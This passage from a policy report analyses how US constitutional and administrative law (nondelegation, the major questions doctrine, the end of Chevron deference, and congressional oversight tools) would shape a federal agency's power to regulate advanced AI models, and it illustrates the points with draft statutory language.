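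The dissent points out that phone companies paid less than 4 percent of the relevant revenue into the fund in 1998 and nearly 37 percent by 2025, though nobody in Congress had voted for the increase. Gorsuch acknowledges that part of the increase came from a shrinking revenue base, but payments from the fund had also nearly doubled after inflation. The majority answers that some of the programs had barely started in 1998. Counting from 1999, the total charge rose only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion after inflation. The majority's baseline seems a fairer measure of whether the FCC ran out of control, but it doesn't address the complaint that the agency chose the amount.

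Gorsuch defends even the absurd $5 trillion cap. He reasons that members would have to explain their vote for it to their constituents, and would pick a lower number to avoid that. A limit can therefore make Congress answerable even when it does little to restrain the agency.

The objection is also about incentives. The separation of powers relies on each branch to guard its own authority, but delegation lets legislators avoid hard votes and gives presidents more power. Courts are then the only branch with a reason to object, and Gorsuch calls their record "feeble". He adds that agency rules change whenever the presidency changes hands, while a statute has to win broad support and so tends to last.

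This argument is strong for AI because some of the most important choices aren't technical. Delaying a model by three months might prevent a cyberattack but also hold up useful medical research. Engineers can estimate both effects, but their training doesn't prepare them to weigh one against the other. The same is true of deciding whether to exempt small developers and whether to let anyone publish a powerful model for free download. An agency that settled these questions under a vague statute would be making the kind of decision that voters normally hold legislators responsible for.

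Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, gave a partial answer in a separate opinion. He argued that an ordinary executive agency works under the president, whom the whole country elects, so its officials aren't simply "unaccountable bureaucrats". But voters judge a president on many issues at once, and a second-term president can't run again. Presidential control gives voters some influence over an AI rule, but less than if their own representatives had voted on it.

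Kagan gave a more practical reply in earlier dissents, which was that Congress often lacks the knowledge and foresight it needs. This is a good reason to let agencies design a test, but a weak reason to let them decide how much delay to accept for more safety.

The objection also assumes that if the courts stop Congress from delegating, Congress will make the rules itself. It might do nothing, which would leave AI subject to voluntary pledges and White House demands with no statute behind them. Those are even harder for voters to control than agency rules. Gorsuch could reply that inaction is also a democratic outcome, since legislators who can't agree on a rule shouldn't let someone else impose one. People who think the risks of AI are urgent will find this reply less persuasive than people who think the country can wait.

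The democratic case is therefore strongest as an argument for a division of labor like the one Bull recommends. Congress would vote on which harms matter, which companies the law covers and what costs the agency may impose, and leave the measurements to the agency.

### The triggers of the major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine got its name and its modern form in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the EPA limit emissions from power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had usually taken this to mean equipment or practices that made a plant cleaner. In 2015 it decided that the best system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court held that such a large change needed clear authorization from Congress, and that this phrase didn't provide it.

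Three features of the EPA's claim triggered the doctrine:

- It was unheralded, because the agency had not used the provision this way before.
- It was transformative, because it turned a regulator of pollution into a planner of the energy system.
- It had vast economic and political significance.

The Court reasoned similarly in other cases. It refused to read a law on "safe and healthful working conditions" as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, or a power to "waive or modify" the rules of loan programs as allowing the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. In each case the words could have covered the policy, but the justices doubted that Congress would have made such a large decision in such general language.

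Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett disagree about what kind of rule the major questions doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule that protects Congress. He argues that courts should require explicit words before reading a doubtful statute as a grant of power, because the president can veto any attempt to take the power back. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading any instruction in context. In the student-loan case, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. Taking them to an amusement park for two days would fit the literal words, but no sensible person would think the parent had agreed to it.

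When the best reading of a statute favors the agency but the words aren't explicit, the agency should win under Barrett's approach but could lose under Gorsuch's.

### How the justices split over tariffs

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court considered whether to apply the doctrine to a president's actions. A 1977 emergency statute lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring a national emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every country, with rates reaching 145 percent on most Chinese goods. No earlier president had used it for tariffs. Six justices held that the statute didn't authorize them, but they gave different reasons.

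| Justices | Did the statute authorize the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applied, and the president lacked clear authorization |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court didn't need it, because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It shouldn't apply to foreign affairs |

Chief Justice John Roberts reviewed the usual triggers for the major questions doctrine. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes because presidents with emergency powers are tempted to find emergencies. He also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his opinion, so it lacked a majority.

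Max Sarinsky, a lawyer at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, argues in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* that the doctrine remains limited, although some lower courts had applied it to any policy with large economic effects. He counts at least five justices, and probably six, who would now require all three triggers before applying it. At least five, he says, use the doctrine to find a statute's best meaning, as Barrett does. But the first count includes Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who never endorsed the triggers. Sarinsky infers from their hostility to the doctrine that they would rarely or never apply it.

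In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, the law professor Ronald Levin suggests that the doctrine may matter less than it used to. Kagan reached the same result as Roberts without it, for essentially the same reasons, and nothing in Roberts's opinion indicates that he would have decided differently if the doctrine didn't exist. Levin considers Barrett's support for the doctrine "nominal at best", now that she describes it as ordinary interpretation.

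The votes can also support the opposite conclusion, because six justices might use the major questions doctrine against a domestic regulator. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine, and the three dissenters accept it for domestic policy. According to Notice & Comment, Kavanaugh, in dissent, would apply it to any domestic executive action of major economic and political significance, a broader trigger than Roberts's. Although Barrett's theory of the doctrine is milder, by Sarinsky's own account she and Gorsuch are the only justices who voted against the government in every recent major questions case.

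An AI agency would be safer planning around the strong reading. Even Kagan asks whether Congress has ever delegated a similar power and whether it would be likely to, so an agency that reads an old law in a surprising way could face skeptical questions from all nine justices. The confined reading is more favorable to an agency doing expensive but familiar work, because if Sarinsky is right, high costs alone won't trigger the doctrine.

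### An old statute that never mentions AI

Suppose the Federal Trade Commission used a decades-old statute against "unfair" business practices to ban the release of powerful AI models without a government licence. The main threat to the rule would be the major questions doctrine, and all three triggers would be present. The commission has no tradition of licensing new technologies, the rule would change its job from punishing misconduct to deciding which products may be released, and the rule would affect one of the most important industries in the country. The vaccine case is a close parallel because the agency there also relied on broad protective language to do something new.

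The nondelegation doctrine would be a smaller problem. A court could hold that "unfair" doesn't cover licensing, and the commission's ordinary work under the statute would survive. The commission could still act against a developer that lied to customers about its safety tests, since it normally punishes deception.

The government would have a better chance with a national security statute. In his *Consumers' Research* opinion, Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, and that the nondelegation doctrine is also weaker there. The tariff ruling weakens this argument, but the argument survives because Roberts relied heavily on Congress's exclusive power over taxes. The 1977 statute still lets a president block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. An order to stop a foreign government from buying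 access to a model would therefore be much easier to defend in court than a requirement to get a licence before releasing one to Americans.

The White House's October 2026 demand for incident reports has an even weaker legal basis, because the government would first have to find a statute that supports it.

### A new statute that names the models and the duties

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to test for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. The law has an agency write the test procedures and lets it move the threshold as far as is requisite to cover models that could cause mass casualties.

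The major questions doctrine poses little threat to duties that Congress names in the statute, because naming them gives courts the clear authorization they look for. Powers that Congress leaves out may not survive. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court noted that the statute listed nine things the president could do, from investigating imports to prohibiting them, and that imposing tariffs wasn't among them. If an AI law listed testing and reporting, and the agency then required its approval before every release, a court could reason the same way, so Congress should explicitly mention licences in the law if it wants the agency to require them.

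This statute should also pass the nondelegation test. It states a policy, and its boundaries are at least as clear as those in *Whitman*. The power to move the threshold resembles the FCC's duty to keep up with technology. The three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* would need two more votes to strike down the statute, and the six justices in the majority have just reaffirmed the existing test.

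Congress could make the law more likely to survive a stricter Court by copying the 1928 tariff statute. Gorsuch describes that statute with some approval because the president could change a rate only within numerical limits and only after finding specific facts. An AI law might let the agency lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten after finding that models below it were dangerous, or raise it by up to the same factor after finding that models above it were harmless. In case rapid progress made that range too narrow, the law could also let the agency go outside it for a limited time, on a finding of imminent hazard like the one in *Touby*, while Congress considered a permanent change.

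### A new statute with one broad instruction

The last possibility is a statute that creates an AI agency and tells it only to "regulate AI in the public interest", for which the nondelegation doctrine is the main threat. Supporters would cite the 1943 broadcasting case, in which the Supreme Court upheld the same phrase, but the Court relied on the rest of that statute to give the phrase its meaning, and the government was allocating a limited number of radio frequencies. A one-line AI law would supply no such context. The agency could choose to prevent catastrophes, protect jobs or help American companies compete, and a court would have no way to tell whether it had followed the law. Since AI now reaches most industries, the statute would also resemble the one the Court struck down in 1935, which had authorized codes of fair competition for industries across the economy.

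The Court still might not strike down the statute. It prefers to read statutes as constitutional where it can, so it could decide that "public interest" covered only serious threats to safety, perhaps citing a preamble or the hearings that led to the law, and the agency would then survive under a mandate that judges had written.

The major questions doctrine would still threaten particular rules. This statute would be better than the old one on unfair practices because Congress would clearly have given the agency some authority over AI. But Congress wouldn't have said whether that authority included licences, limits on training or the power to shut a model down. The agency might have to defend each of these powers separately in court, and it could wait years to learn which ones it had.

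## How courts review agency rules since the end of Chevron deference

Even when Congress has clearly and lawfully given an agency power over AI, the agency has to defend its rules in court. The third premise of the argument for delegation is that courts will respect the agency's choices. How much they respect them depends on what the challenger says the agency got wrong.

Suppose Congress requires safety tests for AI models that could give "substantial help" in making biological weapons, and an agency applies the requirement to every model above a certain size. A developer might argue that the agency reads "substantial help" too broadly, or that it misjudged what models of that size can do. Or the developer might accept the agency's reading and evidence but argue that the agency had no good reason to demand an expensive test when a cheaper one was available.

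| What the court must decide | Before June 2024 | Since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute means | Judges accepted the agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute | Judges decide for themselves |
| Whether the agency has the facts right | Judges deferred to the agency if it had adequate evidence | No change |
| Whether the agency's policy choice is reasoned | Judges deferred to the agency if it explained its choice | No change |

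### Chevron's two steps

Chevron deference came from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources". The EPA let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists argued that each machine was a source, and the wording of the statute fit either reading.

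The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's rule and set out two steps for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. A judge first used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to decide whether Congress had answered the precise question. If it had, the agency's view made no difference. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The theory was that when Congress left a gap, it implicitly authorized the agency to fill it.

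Chevron let agencies change how they interpreted ambiguous statutes, which would have suited a regulator of fast-moving technology. It also let each new administration undo the previous one's rules. At the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), Justice Gorsuch complained that successive administrations had reversed one another's rules on broadband internet.

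Judges never agreed on how unclear a statute had to be before they should defer to an agency. One appeals judge found most of the disputed statutes ambiguous, while another said that in ten years on the bench he had never needed Chevron's second step, in which a court defers to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court last deferred under Chevron in 2016, but lower courts still had to apply it.

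### What Loper Bright changed and what it left standing

Six Supreme Court justices overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about who pays for observers on fishing boats. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". The same part of the act requires deference to agencies on facts and policy but not on law, and Roberts inferred that Congress did not want courts to defer on legal questions. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and judges must find that meaning however hard it is. Earlier decisions that upheld particular rules under Chevron remain good law.

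A fixed statutory meaning could cause problems for an AI agency. A statute might cover "advanced" AI models without defining the word. Under Chevron, the agency could have redefined it every few years. Now, if a court decides what "advanced" means, the agency must follow that definition until Congress changes the statute.

The agency would be much freer if the best reading of the statute was that Congress had left the choice to it. Roberts gave three examples of statutes that do this:

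- Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. Under one nuclear safety law, companies must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase by regulation.
- Congress can let an agency "fill up the details" of a program.
- Congress can use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" to describe what the agency may do.

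In these cases a court still decides whether Congress granted the power and what its limits are. Within those limits, it asks only whether the agency reasoned properly. Roman Martinez, the lawyer for the fishing companies in *Relentless*, accepted this at oral argument. He said that if Congress lets an agency pick red, blue or green, the agency makes the choice, but whether pink counts as red is a legal question for the court.

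Some disputes involve both law and fact. Justice Barrett suggested to Martinez that the meaning of "drug" might be a legal question, while the agency could decide whether a particular cholesterol treatment was one. Martinez largely agreed. Roberts acknowledged that in the 1940s the Court had sometimes deferred to agencies on such questions, including a labor board's finding that newspaper sellers were "employees", but he described its practice as inconsistent. An agency regulating AI therefore can't be sure how much courts would defer to its decision that a particular model meets a statutory definition.

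Some scholars think *Loper Bright* changed little, because courts can keep deferring to agencies by treating the gaps in statutes as delegations of power. Hickman and Wildermuth disagree in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*. They argue that courts used to look for ambiguity in the words an agency was interpreting but must now look at the words that gave the agency its power, so an agency can no longer win a case just by showing that a statute is unclear.

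### The weight of an agency's opinion

Judges don't have to accept an agency's reading of a statute, but they can still give it weight under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 Supreme Court decision that *Loper Bright* left in place. The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned, and whether it has been consistent. Roberts added that a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since. A reading can also be more informative when it depends on facts within the agency's expertise.

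An AI agency could do well on some of these points, for example by publishing experiments showing that a model's advice on failed laboratory steps is more useful to a novice than a list of ingredients, and using them to explain its reading of "substantial help". But it would do badly on consistency if it revised that reading whenever models improved. The agency would be safer making such updates under a power to set or define something, because it would then only have to give good reasons for the change.

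### Justice Kagan on AI and the Chief Justice's reply

Justice Kagan made her remark that Congress can barely see a week ahead on AI during oral argument in *Relentless*, which the Court decided together with *Loper Bright*. She had asked Martinez to imagine that Congress passes an AI bill giving many powers to a new agency or to existing ones. The bill would inevitably contain gaps that nobody had noticed. If the normal methods of interpretation didn't resolve them, she asked, would Congress want judges to fill those gaps, or people who know about AI?

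Kagan pointed out that agency staff can investigate facts, consult the public and report to an elected president. She said of the justices, "We don't even know what the questions are about AI". Martinez replied that Congress should set the rules for AI and could delegate some policy choices, but that courts should interpret the law.

Justice Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* gives examples from real cases. One court had to consider when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", another when a population of squirrels is "distinct" from others of the same species, and a third how much aircraft noise is compatible with the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon. Kagan argues that agencies are better placed than judges to answer these questions, because a dictionary won't settle them and the answers depend on scientific knowledge, experience of running the program, or a choice between competing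 goods.

Roberts replies that Congress leaves many ambiguities in statutes by accident, so it is a fiction to treat them as grants of power to agencies. Many also have nothing to do with science. When an ambiguity does involve science, the parties and the agency can explain the science to the judge, who can give the agency's view extra weight. If Congress wants an agency to decide, it can say so in the statute.

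Kagan's best evidence is that Congress rarely opted out of Chevron. Legislators could have done so in any of the hundreds of statutes they drafted during its forty years, but she knew of only two provisions that did. This suggests that Congress was content with the arrangement, although it could also mean that few members cared enough to fight over it.

Roberts's answer is adequate for gaps that Congress can foresee, since drafters can assign them to the agency in advance. It is weaker for gaps that nobody foresees, and AI will probably produce more of those than most subjects. Congress might respond by restoring Chevron for AI alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists a law codifying Chevron as an option for Congress, and notes that the majority based its decision entirely on the APA. Martinez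 told Kagan that he thought such a law would be unconstitutional, and the Court has not decided the question.

### Technical predictions and policy choices

Courts review an agency's policy choices, and usually its factual findings in rulemaking, under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) explains that this is difficult because courts are supposed to hold agencies to account but lack the agencies' scientific expertise and shouldn't become amateur policymakers.

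The strongest precedent for deference on technical questions is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear waste, once in permanent storage, would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent storage site existed, but the commission's staff believed that someone would develop the technology. An environmental group sued, and an appeals court ruled against the commission.

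The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The commission had been open about the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and made cautious estimates elsewhere in the same analysis. The Court held that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the "frontiers of science".

That description would fit many forecasts about AI, such as predictions about whether models of a certain size will soon be able to run a cyberattack unaided. But the precedent protects optimistic predictions as well as cautious ones. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent storage site for waste from commercial reactors. A court could likewise uphold an AI agency's assumption that developers will find a way to control much more capable models.

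The Supreme Court returned to the subject of deference to agencies in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court found the board's environmental study inadequate because it hadn't fully considered the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause elsewhere. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the justices reversed 8–0, partly because the lower court had not shown the board enough deference.

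Five of the eight justices joined Justice Kavanaugh's opinion. Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* quotes its standard that courts shouldn't micromanage an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an environmental study if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes Kavanaugh's one-word summary of the principle, "Deference".

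The Court's deference to the agency in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* surprised some lawyers because it came less than a year after *Loper Bright*. Glicksman (2025) saw a conflict between two of the Court's tendencies, and remarked in his subtitle that deference had become a bedrock principle "all of a sudden". The two decisions are consistent, though, because *Loper Bright* concerns what a statute means and *Seven County* concerns choices that a statute leaves to the agency.

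How far the new decision reaches is less certain. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) does not settle whether the Court clarified the old standard or announced a new one. The case also involved a law that only requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act, and judges might look harder at a rule that forces companies to spend money.

Agencies do lose under the deferential standard. In 1983, less than three weeks after the nuclear waste decision, the Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA for scrapping a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had decided that the seatbelts would do little good, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. In June 2024, the day before *Loper Bright*, five justices suspended an EPA plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state lines. The EPA had designed the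 plan for 23 states, and court orders had since put it on hold in 12 of them. The majority thought the EPA had probably failed to explain why the plan still made sense for the other 11.

The EPA's defeat shows that if the facts change while an agency is writing an AI rule, the agency must address the change or risk losing the rule in court. Developers will release new models during almost any comment period, and the rule's opponents can submit comments about each one.

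### How often agencies win

The best numbers on Chevron's effect come from *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a 2017 study by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker. They examined 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 71 percent of the time overall, but their win rate varied widely with the standard the judges used.

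| Standard | Share of interpretations upheld |
|---|---|
| Chevron | 77% |
| Skidmore | 56% |
| No deference | 39% |

When judges reached Chevron's second step, they upheld the agency 94 percent of the time.

The study doesn't establish that agencies will now lose an extra 20 to 40 percent of these cases. Judges had some freedom to choose the standard, and they may have been more willing to apply Chevron when they already found an agency's reading convincing. The agencies' strongest cases may also have been the ones that qualified for Chevron. The study covers only disputes over what statutes mean, so it doesn't show how agencies fare on questions of fact or policy.

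The Congressional Research Service expected the end of Chevron to matter most in the lower courts. It thought agencies might lose more often there, but that judges could soften the effect by relying on Skidmore or by finding more express delegations. A simple comparison of win rates before and after 2024 would be hard to interpret in any case. Agencies may now write more cautious rules, and the Trump administration has stopped defending some of its predecessor's. A few early rulings are more informative, because they show what the judges looked for:

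- In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the Federal Trade Commission's ban on noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival firm. The commission had relied on a general power to make rules, which the judge held did not authorize binding rules of this kind.
- In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the Labor Department's use of a minimum salary to decide which managers and professionals are exempt from overtime pay. Congress had expressly told the department to define those groups.
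- In January 2025 another appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favoring some traffic over the rest. The judges decided for themselves which legal category broadband belonged to, and the commission had picked the wrong one.

In these three cases, the agency won only where it had express power to define the disputed terms, though three cases are too few to establish a win rate.

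### New challengers to old rules

An agency rule that survives the first round of lawsuits may still be struck down later. In 2011 the Federal Reserve limited the fees that merchants pay banks on debit card purchases. Retailers who thought the limit was too high sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld nearly all of the rule in 2014, deferring to the Federal Reserve under Chevron.

A new business can challenge a federal rule that is older than the business itself. The usual deadline for suing the federal government is six years, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this period starts when the rule first injures the company that is suing. The case involved Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 and in 2021 joined a lawsuit against a rule the Federal Reserve had issued in 2011. The government had argued that the six years started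 when the rule was issued.

Justice Jackson warned in dissent that this would bring a flood of lawsuits against settled rules. With Chevron gone, the decision also lets challengers reopen questions that courts have already decided in agencies' favor. In August 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota, who wasn't bound by the 2014 ruling, read the statute without deferring to the Federal Reserve and found the rule unlawful. The judge left the rule in force during the agency's appeal.

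New AI developers appear all the time, so an AI safety rule could face new legal challenges for as long as it exists. Congress can prevent most of these by setting a deadline in the statute that runs from the date of the agency's decision. It has already set such a deadline, of 60 days, for several agencies, and the Supreme Court distinguished these deadlines from the general one. A company could usually still object later if the agency tried to penalize it under the rule, unless Congress barred that too.

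### Two ways to write the same power

Hickman and Wildermuth sort grants of rulemaking power into three types:

- A specific grant names the subject of the rules. The health reform law of 2010, for example, told a department to set criteria for certifying insurance plans and listed eight things the criteria had to cover.
- A general or "housekeeping" grant lets an agency make whatever rules it needs to carry out the statute. It usually sits among the administrative provisions, away from the main duties.
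- A hybrid grant uses similarly general words but sits inside a section about a particular subject, which limits what the words can mean.

One proposal is that courts should defer to reasoned choices under specific and hybrid grants of rulemaking authority, but use their own judgment when an agency relies on a housekeeping grant. The Supreme Court hasn't adopted this approach, though none of the delegations it cited as examples in *Loper Bright* was a housekeeping grant.

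The Foundation for American Innovation offers a template for granting agencies specific rulemaking powers. Congress would order an agency to issue regulations on a named subject, list what they must include "at a minimum", and set an 18-month deadline for the final rules and a date when the rulemaking power expires. The responsible committee would also publish a list of every rule it believes the bill authorizes. The foundation found in August 2026 that no committee or drafting office in Congress had changed how it writes delegations since *Loper Bright*.

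To see what difference the drafting makes, suppose Congress enacts this vague clause:

> A developer of an advanced AI model shall take reasonable precautions against catastrophic misuse. The Secretary may issue such rules as are necessary to carry out this Act.

The agency then requires outside biologists to spend two weeks testing every model trained with more than 10^25 operations before it is released. A developer whose model is just above that threshold sues.

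The court would first decide what an "advanced" model is. Congress didn't ask the agency to define the word, so the court would look for its best meaning, perhaps using dictionaries and the rest of the statute. It might conclude that the word covers only the most capable models of the day, in which case the developer would win. Even if the court agreed with the agency about "advanced", the developer could argue that "reasonable precautions" are steps a company chooses for itself and don't include a test by outsiders.

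The government would argue that "reasonable" and "necessary" are the kind of flexible words that *Loper Bright* mentions. But "reasonable" describes the developer's duty here, and "necessary" appears in a housekeeping grant. Judges would probably split on this argument. Under *Skidmore*, a judge might find the agency's experiments persuasive but wouldn't have to defer to them.

Now suppose Congress adapts the foundation's template:

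> The Secretary shall issue regulations establishing safety tests that a developer must complete before releasing a covered model. The tests shall measure whether the model gives substantial help with (1) biological or chemical weapons, (2) cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or (3) any other activity that the Secretary finds to pose a comparable risk of mass casualties. The Secretary shall define "substantial help" by regulation. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than another number that the Secretary finds requisite to cover models capable of such help. The Secretary shall issue final regulations within 18 months.

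If the agency issued the same rule, the court would still begin by reading the statute for itself. It would find that Congress had required tests before release and had let the Secretary move the threshold for a stated purpose. The developer's best remaining argument would be that models trained with 10^25 operations can't give substantial help with any of these things. That dispute is about evidence and prediction, so the court should defer if the agency has test results and has explained them.

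A court could still send the rule back if commenters had shown that a two-day test catches the same problems and the agency had ignored them. The agency could then fix its explanation and reissue the rule, but if it had lost over the meaning of "advanced", it would have to ask Congress for a new statute.

The draft omits the template's phrase "at a minimum" because that phrase makes the list a floor and sets no upper limit on the agency's power. The third item on the list also lets the agency add tests, but only for comparable risks of mass casualties. If developers discovered that models can help sabotage dams, which Congress hadn't anticipated, the agency could add a test by finding that the risk was comparable, and a court would review that finding with deference. If the agency instead used the third item to require tests for job losses, the court would decide that the statute didn't allow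 it, regardless of the agency's expertise.

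## How Congress can keep hold of a power it has delegated

The fourth premise of the argument for delegation is that the agency will serve the aims of the statute. Congress can try to ensure this in advance by writing procedures, deadlines, expiry dates and required findings into the law. It can also respond after the agency acts, with hearings, budget cuts or a vote to cancel a rule.

Congress can partly replace limits set in advance with the power to correct an agency afterward. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) explains that limits set in advance stop an agency from using some of its knowledge, so a legislature that can easily correct the agency later should set fewer of them. Legislatures seem to do this. Gersen cites research finding that members of Congress on an agency's oversight committee are less likely to seek restrictions in the statute, and that US states whose legislatures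 can veto rules tend to write less detailed laws.

### Why correction afterward often fails

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) that Congress can't rely on new legislation to correct an agency that strays from what Congress intended. For example, suppose no law requires AI developers to test models before release. The House wants 10 weeks of testing, the Senate wants 8 and the president wants 6, and each prefers results closer to its own number. They pass a statute that leaves the details to an agency, which they all expect to require 9 weeks.

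- If the agency requires 7 weeks, the president likes this better than the original deal and will veto any attempt to restore it.
- If the agency requires 4 weeks, all three want more. But 4 is only 2 away from the president's number, so the president will now reject anything above 8. The three can agree on a new figure, but they can't get back to 9.

The president accepted 9 weeks only because the alternative was no testing at all. Once the agency has acted, the alternative is the agency's rule, which changes the bargain Congress can get. The example leaves out veto overrides and treats the dispute as a one-time event. In practice, members of Congress deal with the same agency every year and have other ways to punish it.

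### Procedure as a form of control

McCubbins and colleagues conclude that Congress should constrain the agency before it acts. Legislators who know what policy they want can write it into the statute. When the right policy depends on changing facts, they can use the agency's procedures to influence its decisions.

Procedures determine whose information an agency has to rely on. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, while under an earlier chemicals law the government had to prove that a product was dangerous. The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be for a new AI model. An agency that can pay for its own research also depends less on what well-organized companies choose to tell it.

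Procedures also slow the agency down. An agency that must publish a proposal and take comments can't surprise Congress with a finished rule, and the groups that supported the statute have time to object. McCubbins and colleagues point out that official reports had criticized these delays for years, and that Congress and presidents had persistently ignored advice to streamline the process. Even when an AI rule has to change quickly, some of the delay helps Congress keep control of the agency.

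Congress can try to "stack the deck" by giving the groups it wants to help a strong position in the agency's procedures. If this works, the agency runs on "autopilot", changing its rules without a new statute as those groups change their minds. This would suit AI well if the favored groups noticed new dangers promptly.

The evidence that procedures steer agencies in this way is weak. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla 1998) examined the comment process during a reform of how Medicare, the health program for older Americans, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. Woods surveyed state administrators and found that where agencies had to analyze the costs and benefits of their rules, administrators thought elected officials had less influence. The first study covers a single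 program and the second measures perceptions, so procedures may still have some effect. But Congress shouldn't assume that a comment period will keep an AI agency following the statute's purpose. Gersen notes that procedures can force an agency to discuss a subject but rarely dictate what it decides.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Congress also has to find out what the agency is doing. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways to do this. In a "police patrol", legislators and their staff inspect a sample of the agency's work for problems. With a "fire alarm", Congress gives outsiders the information and legal rights they need to notice a problem and complain, and legislators step in when someone does. Fire alarms take much less of Congress's time, so holding few hearings doesn't prove that Congress has lost control.

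One objection is that somebody has to respond to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) note that these systems sometimes depend on individual legislators choosing to intervene, and that researchers know much less about when legislators do so than about the procedures themselves. The agency also has to believe that Congress can punish it, and the example of the testing rule casts doubt on that.

Gersen raises a more serious problem for AI. Groups sound the alarm when they dislike a decision, so if an agency and the companies it regulates agree on a weak rule, the companies will stay quiet. The public may not notice the weakness, because a poor test for biological weapons risk might produce no visible failure until a disaster.

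Congress can rely on other people to report problems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act draft would protect employees who report violations by their companies, and California and Illinois also require large developers to provide an anonymous way to report problems internally. These provisions mainly help expose misconduct by developers. To expose a failing regulator, Congress could give the agency's staff the same protection and require the agency to publish its test methods so that outside researchers could criticize them. Congress would still need to check classified tests regularly itself, because outsiders can't see them.

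### Today's coalition and tomorrow's

The theory so far treats Congress as a single body with lasting aims. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle objected to this in a 1989 commentary on the article by McCubbins and colleagues. The coalition that passes a statute can lose the next election, and a new coalition may use hearings and budgets to push the agency in another direction. This shift, called coalitional drift, can happen even if the agency's officials have no agenda of their own.

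The two kinds of drift call for opposite remedies. Annual budgets keep an agency responsive to whoever holds power, including people who opposed the statute. Strict procedures or an independent board can protect the original bargain, but they constrain later legislators, who may know more. Gersen cites evidence that state legislators use insulated boards more often when the political future is less certain. For AI, a coalition in 2027 might lock in a definition of dangerous models that looks badly mistaken by 2030.

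Deadlines are a partial solution because a coalition can use them to make the agency finish a rule while the coalition's allies are still in office. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) found that Congress was more likely to set deadlines for rules when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster under unified control, and faster still when they had a deadline. Deadlines help get a first rule written, but they don't guarantee that the agency will update it under a less friendly government.

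A recurring deadline is more useful for AI. If the statute required a review of the compute threshold every year, an agency that did nothing would visibly break the law, and someone with standing could sue to make it act. Congress can expose inaction through hearings, but it can't fix it with a disapproval vote, because there is no rule to disapprove. The deadline has to be realistic. Gersen warns that an unreasonable one makes bad decisions more likely, and courts may then overturn them.

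### The end of the legislative veto

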